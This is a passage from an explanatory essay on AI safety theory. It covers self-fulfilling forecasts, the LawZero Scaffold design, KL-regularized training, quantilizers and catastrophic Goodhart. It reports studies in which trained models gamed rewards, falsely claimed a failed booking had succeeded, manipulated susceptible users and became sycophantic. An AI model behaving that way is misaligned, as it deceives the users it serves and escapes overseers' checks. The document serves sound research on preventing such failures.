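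This removes the incentive to steer towards predictable events, but nobody observes p directly. The estimator that Boeken and colleagues propose needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a given bank in a given week has only one. The two consistent forecasts also get the same score, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to avoid a run.

Perdomo and colleagues drew a related distinction in their 2020 work on performative prediction, and Oesterheld and colleagues adapt it to probability forecasts. A forecast is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when its effect on the outcome is taken into account. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best forecast for the outcomes it produces, with those outcomes held fixed. For the first bank, 0.2 and 0.95 are both stable, but only 0.95 is optimal under log loss.

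Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that aiming for stability could be safer, because the system's starting point, rather than a goal, determines which consistent forecast it reaches. If we repeatedly replace a guess with the true chance of a run that would follow from publishing it, a first guess of 0.4 leads to 0.2, and a first guess of 0.6 leads to 0.95. But 0.6 is the most natural first guess, since it is the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. A system can therefore arrive at the harmful forecast without any incentive to prefer it.

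### Asking about a release without making one

In LawZero's design, Bengio and colleagues make the release part of the question. They train the predictor to estimate how likely a run would be if the newspaper published 0.2, 0.95 or any other figure. The predictor doesn't choose the figure in each question, and its released forecasts aren't scored. The table gives the expected log loss of three predictors if the training questions use 0.2 and 0.95 equally often.

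| Predictor | If 0.2 were published | If 0.95 were published | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answers, 0.2 and 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Always answers 0.95 | 2.41 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| Always answers 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.54 | 1.02 |

The second question is still easier than the first, but a predictor can't use its answers to get more easy questions. Its best strategy is to answer each question correctly. The dataset also stays fixed, and no learning signal passes back through the released forecast.

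The question must treat the release of a forecast as an intervention, because a published forecast can also be evidence. Suppose 10% of banks are insolvent, and that newspapers have published alarming forecasts about 80% of insolvent banks and 5% of sound ones. A reader who sees such a forecast should raise the probability that the bank is insolvent from 10% to 64%. But a system working out what would happen if it published an alarming figure has learned nothing about the bank, so its estimate should stay at 10%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a hypothetical release to change the predictor's estimates of the future but not of the past.

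With the data fixed, the posterior gives one answer to each question whose premise has positive probability. The figures 0.2 and 0.95 are correct answers to different questions, so they don't conflict. A question that doesn't mention the release also has a single answer. If the prior on the published figure is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of a run is the average of 0.2 and 0.95, which is 0.575. But publishing 0.575 would make the chance 0.95, so having a unique posterior doesn't settle which figure to publish.

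Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting the hypothetical answers right is an open problem, and it applies here too. Heitzig adds that only the published forecast gets an outcome, so the predictor has to infer the results of other forecasts from its causal model. An honest mistake in that model about how readers react can rule out a safer forecast. For example, if the model wrongly implies that depositors panic at any figure above 0.15, the predictor will calculate that publishing 0.2 would cause a run, and 0.95 will look like the only consistent forecast.

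### Choosing among consistent forecasts

In LawZero's design, separate code called the *Scaffold* selects what to publish. It could run the predictor once for each percentage from 0 to 100, assuming that figure is published, and keep the figures that match the predictor's output. For the first bank, 20% and 95% would remain, and the code would need a rule for choosing between them.

LawZero has suggested different rules. In the March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues propose making the choice without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues instead allow the Scaffold to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, provided the rule is explicit and open to audit.

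If "least committal" means most uncertain, both rules give 0.2 for the first bank. They differ for a bank whose consistent forecasts are 0.05 and 0.5.

| Selection rule | Bank with 0.2 and 0.95 | Bank with 0.05 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Least committal | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lower predicted harm | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Lower expected log loss | 0.95 | 0.05 |

At the second bank, the March rule makes a run ten times as likely as the July rule does. The March rule selects without taking consequences into account, but its choice still affects what happens. The July rule is better for depositors, but it gives the whole system a preference about what happens and requires someone to define harm correctly. It also depends on the accuracy of the predictor's harm estimates.

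Bengio and colleagues accept this because the preference is in code that people can inspect. They also accept criteria such as performance on fixed data and how closely a forecast meets the consistency condition. Predicted harm can settle the choice at the first bank, but these two criteria can't, because the same predictor produced both candidates and both meet the condition exactly.

An engineer might add the third rule in the table, "publish whichever forecast we expect to be more accurate", in good faith, but at the first bank it would lead to the run. Writing the rule down doesn't make it safe unless an auditor notices which outcomes it favours.

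LawZero's guardrail gives some protection against a bad choice of forecast. If no forecast is published, the chance of a run is 0.6. Publishing 0.95 would raise it to 0.95, increasing the log-odds of harm by 2.54, so a guardrail with a threshold below 2.54 would withhold that forecast. But publishing 0.2 would have cut the chance to 0.2. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding is risky need separate analysis.

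Heitzig objects to letting the system choose among consistent forecasts, because a capable system could learn to use that choice to bring about outcomes it prefers. He proposes publishing a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. In the version that uses ranges, the published set is the smallest range that contains the probability the event would have if no forecast were published and that remains correct however readers narrow it down.

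For the first bank, the range must include 0.6. Publishing 0.6 would make the chance 0.95, so the range must include 0.95 too. Every figure between them also leads to 0.95, so the published range is 0.6 to 0.95. The system can't steer on purpose because it has no discretion over the range, but depositors who read it will still panic. Heitzig recognizes that the smallest range depends on the no-forecast chance, and offers a wider version that includes every consistent forecast. Here it would run from 0.2 to 0.95, which is too wide to help most readers.

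### When no forecast comes true

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a regulator lends money to a troubled bank whenever the published chance of a run is 0.5 or higher. The actual chance is 0.05 with the loan and 0.7 without it. No published forecast can match the actual chance, because publishing 0.7 leads to the loan and publishing 0.05 does not.

Bengio and colleagues say that the Scaffold can then publish a forecast that comes close to meeting the condition. The closest whole percentage is 49%, which is 21 points below the true chance of 70%. Publishing 50% would bring in the regulator and cut the chance of a run to 5%, making the forecast wrong by 45 points. The more accurate forecast is much more dangerous, so a designer has to decide how much inaccuracy to accept for safety.

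Boeken and colleagues avoid this dilemma by making a separate forecast for each possible decision, such as a 5% chance if the regulator lends and 70% if it doesn't. In their example, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads to social distancing that prevents them, but separate forecasts with and without distancing can both be correct. This works when the forecast affects the event only through the decision it is conditioned on. If depositors also read the forecast and panic, releasing it can still change the chances under either decision. The method is little help at the first bank, where the forecast acts through depositors' withdrawals, because a forecast conditioned on those withdrawals would come close to assuming the answer.

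Forecasters can still have a reason to lie in conditional forecasts if they are scored on what happens next. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the decision-maker picks the first option and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first option has only a 0.2 chance, the decision-maker picks the second and the expected error falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because the first option is never tried. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this kind of manipulation in general.

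One of their remedies rewards the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. This aligns the forecaster with the decision-maker, but it gives the forecaster the stake in outcomes that LawZero wants to exclude. Training on a fixed dataset avoids both problems.

### What an unread forecast leaves out

A *counterfactual oracle* avoids the feedback between forecast and event by predicting a world that its answer can't influence. Oesterheld and colleagues associate this approach with Armstrong and O'Rorke's 2017 work. In the bank example, the oracle would predict how likely a run is if nobody reads its answer. If it is scored only on worlds where its answers go unread, it can't improve its score by causing a run, and there are no competing fixed points to choose between.

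The correct answer to that question is 0.6. If the newspaper publishes that figure, depositors panic and the chance of a run rises to 0.95. The oracle answered its question correctly, but readers got a figure that was 35 points too low. The published forecast has an expected log loss of 0.53 nats, which is worse than that of either consistent forecast. Heitzig makes the same objection in general terms, saying that once someone has read the answer, the assumption that nobody would read it is false.

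He also directs this objection at LawZero's March overview, but it does not apply there. In Fornasiere and colleagues' training, the question is what would happen "if you were to output q", which includes the effects of releasing q. The objection applies only when a question is posed on the assumption that the answer has no effect.

The assumption reduces accuracy more for some subjects than for others. It doesn't make a rain forecast less accurate, because the weather doesn't respond to the forecast. It also does no harm to a forecast of a bank run if the analyst who reads it keeps it secret and doesn't act on it. Forecasts of elections, prices and epidemics become much less accurate if many people change their behaviour in response, and these are often the cases in which people most want a forecast.

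If a guardrail's likelihoods assume that answers have no effect, it will calculate that publishing any answer adds no harm, so it would approve a forecast that causes a bank run as readily as one that prevents it. LawZero's guardrail uses the chance of harm without release only as a baseline, which it compares with the chance of harm if the system publishes q.

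## How much a harmless prior limits a conditioned system

A chatbot conditioned on its user's approval favours replies for their effects, but its target also contains a prior, which suggests a fallback argument for safety. If the original model almost never does anything harmful, a target close to that model should be almost harmless too, whatever the reward measures. The argument depends on what "close" means, because even a modest divergence can allow outputs that the original model would almost never produce.

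### A one-in-a-million reply

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply with probability p = 10⁻⁶, and this reply earns Δ more reward than any other. If all the other replies earn the same reward, the formula for π* gives

posterior odds = [p / (1 − p)] × exp(Δ/β)

The table shows the result for Δ = 20.

| Temperature | exp(20/β) | Posterior probability | KL from prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
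| β = 4 | 148 | 0.00015 | 0.0006 |
| β = 2 | 22,026 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| β = 1.5 | 617,000 | 0.38 | 4.6 |
| β = 1 | 485 million | 0.998 | 13.8 |

The reply becomes more likely than not once Δ/β exceeds ln(1/p), which is 13.8 here. Lowering β from 2 to 1 therefore makes the rare reply nearly certain.

Some developers periodically replace the reference model with the current one, which can effectively lower β without their noticing. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that k rounds of this should have the same optimum as a single round at β/k. Two rounds at β = 2 would thus raise the probability of the harmful reply from 2% to 99.8%. In that paper's experiments, the resets affected the reward model's score roughly as predicted, but the true reward was higher than without resets. The optimum alone therefore doesn't predict how much harm training does.

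A reward advantage of 20 for a harmful reply would usually be a mistake in the reward, and a hard one to find. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a set of rare bad outputs that an automated judge overrates. Suppose 100 harmful replies have a combined prior probability of 10⁻⁶. Their true score is −1, the judge gives them 20, and both scores are 0 for every other reply. The judge's average error over the original model's outputs is only about 0.00002, so the judge would look almost perfect in an ordinary audit.

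Paying experts to label the original model's outputs hardly helps if each label corrects the judge on that output alone. Under the paper's theorem, even with 71 million labels, the trained model at β = 1 would still produce harmful replies at least 98% of the time, with 95% confidence, because many of the 100 replies would still be unlabelled. The paper proposes labelling outputs that training could plausibly make common, even if they are rare now, in which case about 1,500 labels would be enough. This assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's, which Dandapanthula and colleagues concede nobody can usually verify. In their experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, labels chosen by their method reduced the exploitation of the judge's errors, while labels on ordinary outputs did not.

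### What a KL budget allows

Instead of fixing β, a developer can fix a budget K for the KL divergence from the prior. Let p be an event's prior probability and q its probability under the trained policy. Sorting outputs into those that bring about the event and those that don't can't increase the divergence, so

K ≥ q ln (q/p) + (1 − q) ln [(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

Separating the terms in p from the terms in q gives

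K ≥ q ln (1/p) + (1 − q) ln [1 / (1 − p)] − H(q)

Here H(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q, which is at most ln 2. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a valid inequality, and rearranging gives

q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln (1/p)

With K = 10 nats and p = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 10.69 / 13.82, or about 0.77. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 0.76, so the bound is nearly tight for these values.

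| KL budget | p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻¹² | p = 10⁻⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 5 nats | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 10 nats | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.09 |

The bound depends on an event's prior probability only through its logarithm, so making the event a million times rarer, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², only halves the bound. Under a budget of 10 nats, the event's probability is guaranteed to stay below 1% only if its prior probability is about 10⁻⁴³⁷ or less.

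KL is also an average, so it can be low even when a small group is harmed. A chatbot that always gave the one-in-a-million reply to 2% of its users, and behaved as before with everyone else, would average only 0.28 nats from its prior.

Steering with ordinary outputs requires even less divergence from the prior. Suppose a chatbot recommends two news sites equally often, and training shifts this to 60% and 40%. The KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, and no reply would look odd to a reviewer, but the shift could matter across millions of readers. Small changes in proportion can therefore make a system harmful even when each output from its prior is harmless on its own.

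### Capping every probability

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter limit called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of actions, ranked by expected utility and weighted by a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action. (This q is a fixed fraction, not the event probability in the KL bound.)

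Apart from ties at the threshold, a quantilizer is the base distribution conditioned on the action being in the top fraction q. It is therefore a posterior whose likelihood is 1 for those actions and 0 for all others. Conditioning removes the others and divides the probability of each remaining action by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/q).

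| Limit on the policy | KL from prior (nats) | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.00001 |
| Any policy within the same KL | 2.3 | 0.20 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.000045 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Any policy within the same KL | 10 | 0.76 |

The cap also limits expected cost. If costs are never negative, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same cost guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

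The guarantee fails if the designer applies it separately to each step. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, each with a base probability of 0.1 and each ranked in the top 10% at its turn. The whole plan has a base probability of 10⁻⁶, but a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time with q = 0.1 carries it out every time. If it chose among whole plans instead, the probability would be at most 10⁻⁵. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and depend heavily on the base distribution.

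*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the stated reward can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If errors in both directions are unlimited, only pure imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately faulty rewards, training imitators on the highest-scoring human runs. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the reward maximizers on the true score in all three games. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, video pinball, was the only game that met the theorem's condition,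 so the experiments support the general idea better than they support the theorem.

### Rewards with extreme errors

A quantilizer's cap is the same however large the reward is, but in KL-regularized training a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential exp(−st) with s > 0.

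If the reward is heavy-tailed under the prior, then for any average reward you name, some policy provably reaches it with a KL divergence from the prior as small as you like. The policy does this by making extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is exp(−√t), which gives an average reward of 2. Each row below adds about 20 to that average.

| Extreme reward: above | Prior probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Order-2 Rényi divergence (nats) |
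|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5% | 0.80 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.2% | 0.19 | 88 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵ | 0.002% | 0.02 | 978 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the original model 99.998% of the time, so its true utility barely changes even though its measured reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The catastrophe is that training brings no benefit. This doesn't refute the fallback argument, because a policy that nearly always copies a harmless model is nearly always harmless. Still, a system that answered ten million questions a day would produce about 200 of the extreme outputs, and their high reward wouldn't guarantee that they were safe.

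With a reward like this, the sum Z is infinite and the posterior π* doesn't exist. Real language models have finitely many outputs, so their rewards can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but they can follow the same pattern over those outputs.

Conditioning on a high reward has the same weakness. If the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required reward eventually brings the expected utility back to the original average, because a very large error is the most likely way for an output to pass. If the errors are very light-tailed and utility has no upper limit, a stricter filter raises expected utility without limit. This improvement requires independence, because if errors occur only in outputs of middling utility, a strict enough filter selects those outputs.

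Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chatbot, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. But light tails don't make the errors independent of utility, and earlier experiments had shown that true performance falls when training optimizes a learned reward too far. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why RLHF succeeds.

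Later work changes either the penalty or the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with a *Rényi divergence*, which gives more weight to large increases in probability. The last column of the table shows that this divergence grows under the same trick that makes KL vanish. The paper proves that limiting the divergence keeps the average reward finite for a class of heavy tails that includes the one in the table. At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any output's probability increases, and a quantilizer caps that factor.

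*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that scores each reply by the estimated probability that people would prefer it to a reference reply, so the score stays between 0 and 1. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overrating unfamiliar replies. The paper reports that a KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model but wasn't needed with the pessimistic one. If that holds more widely, the reward model's accuracy on unusual outputs matters more than closeness to the prior.

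### When the prior is a prediction of people

So far the harmless prior has been a known distribution. In practice it is usually a model trained to imitate people, and the model may not be harmless even if the people are. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an ideal imitator that predicts by Bayes' rule over all computable hypotheses and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs.

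Suppose the imitator considers two hypotheses about the people it has observed. Under the first, they will go on behaving as they always have. Under the second, they behave identically until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards they do whatever earns the most reward. Both hypotheses predict the past equally well, so past data can't separate them. If the program for the second is 10 bits longer, its weight stays at about a thousandth of the first one's. When the event occurs, an agent can follow the second hypothesis for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 6.9 nats.

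The theorem generalizes this example. After any unprecedented event, there is a near-optimal policy whose distance from the imitator depends on how simply a program can describe the event, the reward function and one number used to set the target. The distance doesn't depend on how safely the people being imitated behaved. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but so slowly that it gives almost no protection. This is dangerous only if earning near-maximal reward is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues assume, and if the agent can find the near-optimal policy.

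Because the imitator is uncertain, it gives some probability to behaviour that it has no evidence against, and the agent makes that behaviour common. Training an imitator keeps the forward KL from the people to the imitator small, but safety requires a small reverse KL from the agent to the people. Suppose people never take an action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1%. If an agent copies the imitator exactly, the KL from the agent to the imitator is zero, but the KL from the agent to the people is infinite.

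An experiment on a language model tested part of this. The Mixtral base model played a student, and an agent built on the same model played a teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The agent's architecture kept it within a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the agent's silence left room for many such replies. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, which made further silence more likely under the base model. With 10 nats, it also tended towards silence, but less reliably. Another language model, used as a judge, rated the original model above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89%.

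Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. So the agent probably diverged more from real teachers than from the model of them. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to the theorem, and the outcome was rude rather than dangerous.

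The proposed remedy is a *pessimistic imitator*, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis. Suppose that under one hypothesis people would certainly stop in a new situation, and under an equally plausible one they would stop with probability 0.4 and carry on with probability 0.6. An ordinary Bayesian imitator carries on with probability 0.3. The pessimistic one stops with probability 0.4, never carries on, and asks for help the rest of the time. If the true description of the people is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent within a given KL divergence of this imitator is within the same KL divergence of the people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models, and an agent that must sometimes wait for help is less useful.

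### Training on users' approval

Experiments on user feedback show how far training can move a well-behaved model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started from a safety-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. These ratings were the reward, and the model could influence them.

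Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use, violence and theft when simulated users wanted encouragement. It also claimed that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. In another test, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and treated everyone else appropriately. An average KL can miss this kind of harm, as in the 0.28-nat example.

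Standard tests for flattery and toxicity barely detected the change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they showed no difference. Adding safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking.

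These results bear on the fallback argument only indirectly, because the main training method doesn't have a posterior as its optimum. Williams and colleagues used repeated rounds of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. KTO compares the model with a reference model, but it passes the comparison through an S-shaped curve instead of subtracting a KL penalty from the reward. If users like a reply 60% of the time and both kinds of rating count equally, the standard loss keeps falling as that reply becomes more probable, so the reply's probability has no ceiling like the essay chatbot's 42%.

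Early tests with a variant of expert iteration gave similar results. In its usual form, expert iteration samples replies, keeps the best and trains on them. With a pass-or-fail filter, one perfect round matches a posterior, but repeated rounds approach reward maximization, as they did for the essay chatbot. The experiments show that a harmless starting point doesn't keep repeated training harmless, but they don't test a single posterior with a fixed prior and a moderate β.

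The users were also simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reactions were unrealistic. Related evidence has since come from a deployed chatbot. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that OpenAI blamed an excessively agreeable update on a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that limited flattery. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), optimization increases flattery when flattering replies are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward outputs. Flattery doesn't have to be rare or extreme for this to happen, and in the essay example it starts at 20%.

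### What the fallback argument needs

Defenders of the fallback argument can reply that most of these failures need a very low β, an unbounded reward or a prior that gives harmful plans too much weight. If the total reward instead stays between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no event's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(1/β), or about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million event reaches about 2% at most. A harmful plan that requires 200 unlikely words, each with probability 0.01, starts at 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ and remains negligible. Under these conditions the target limits increases in probability as a quantilizer does, even if the reward depends on consequences.

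The reply is sound, but each of its conditions is hard to meet. The limit on reward must cover the whole task. An agent that can earn up to 1 at each of 20 steps has a total range of 20, which at β = 1 can make the one-in-a-million reply nearly certain. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, even a reward between 0 and 1 can multiply the odds of one reply over another by up to exp(1,000). Bounding the reward can also distort it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, clipping a stock-trading agent's rewards would remove its incentive to limit the size of very large losses.

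The prior must also assign low probability to harmful plans as a whole, including simple ones. A long plan is improbable only if it stays surprising throughout. Mixtral's silent teacher needed a few unlikely replies at the start, but then silence became the expected continuation.

Sampling can't easily establish that harmful behaviour is rare enough. To be 95% confident that an event has a probability below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million samples in which it doesn't occur. If training could then multiply that probability by 22,000, the tester would need about 66 billion such samples to be equally confident that the final probability is below one in a million. The tester would also have to recognize harm whenever it occurred and sample from the situations the system will meet, including ones that have never happened.
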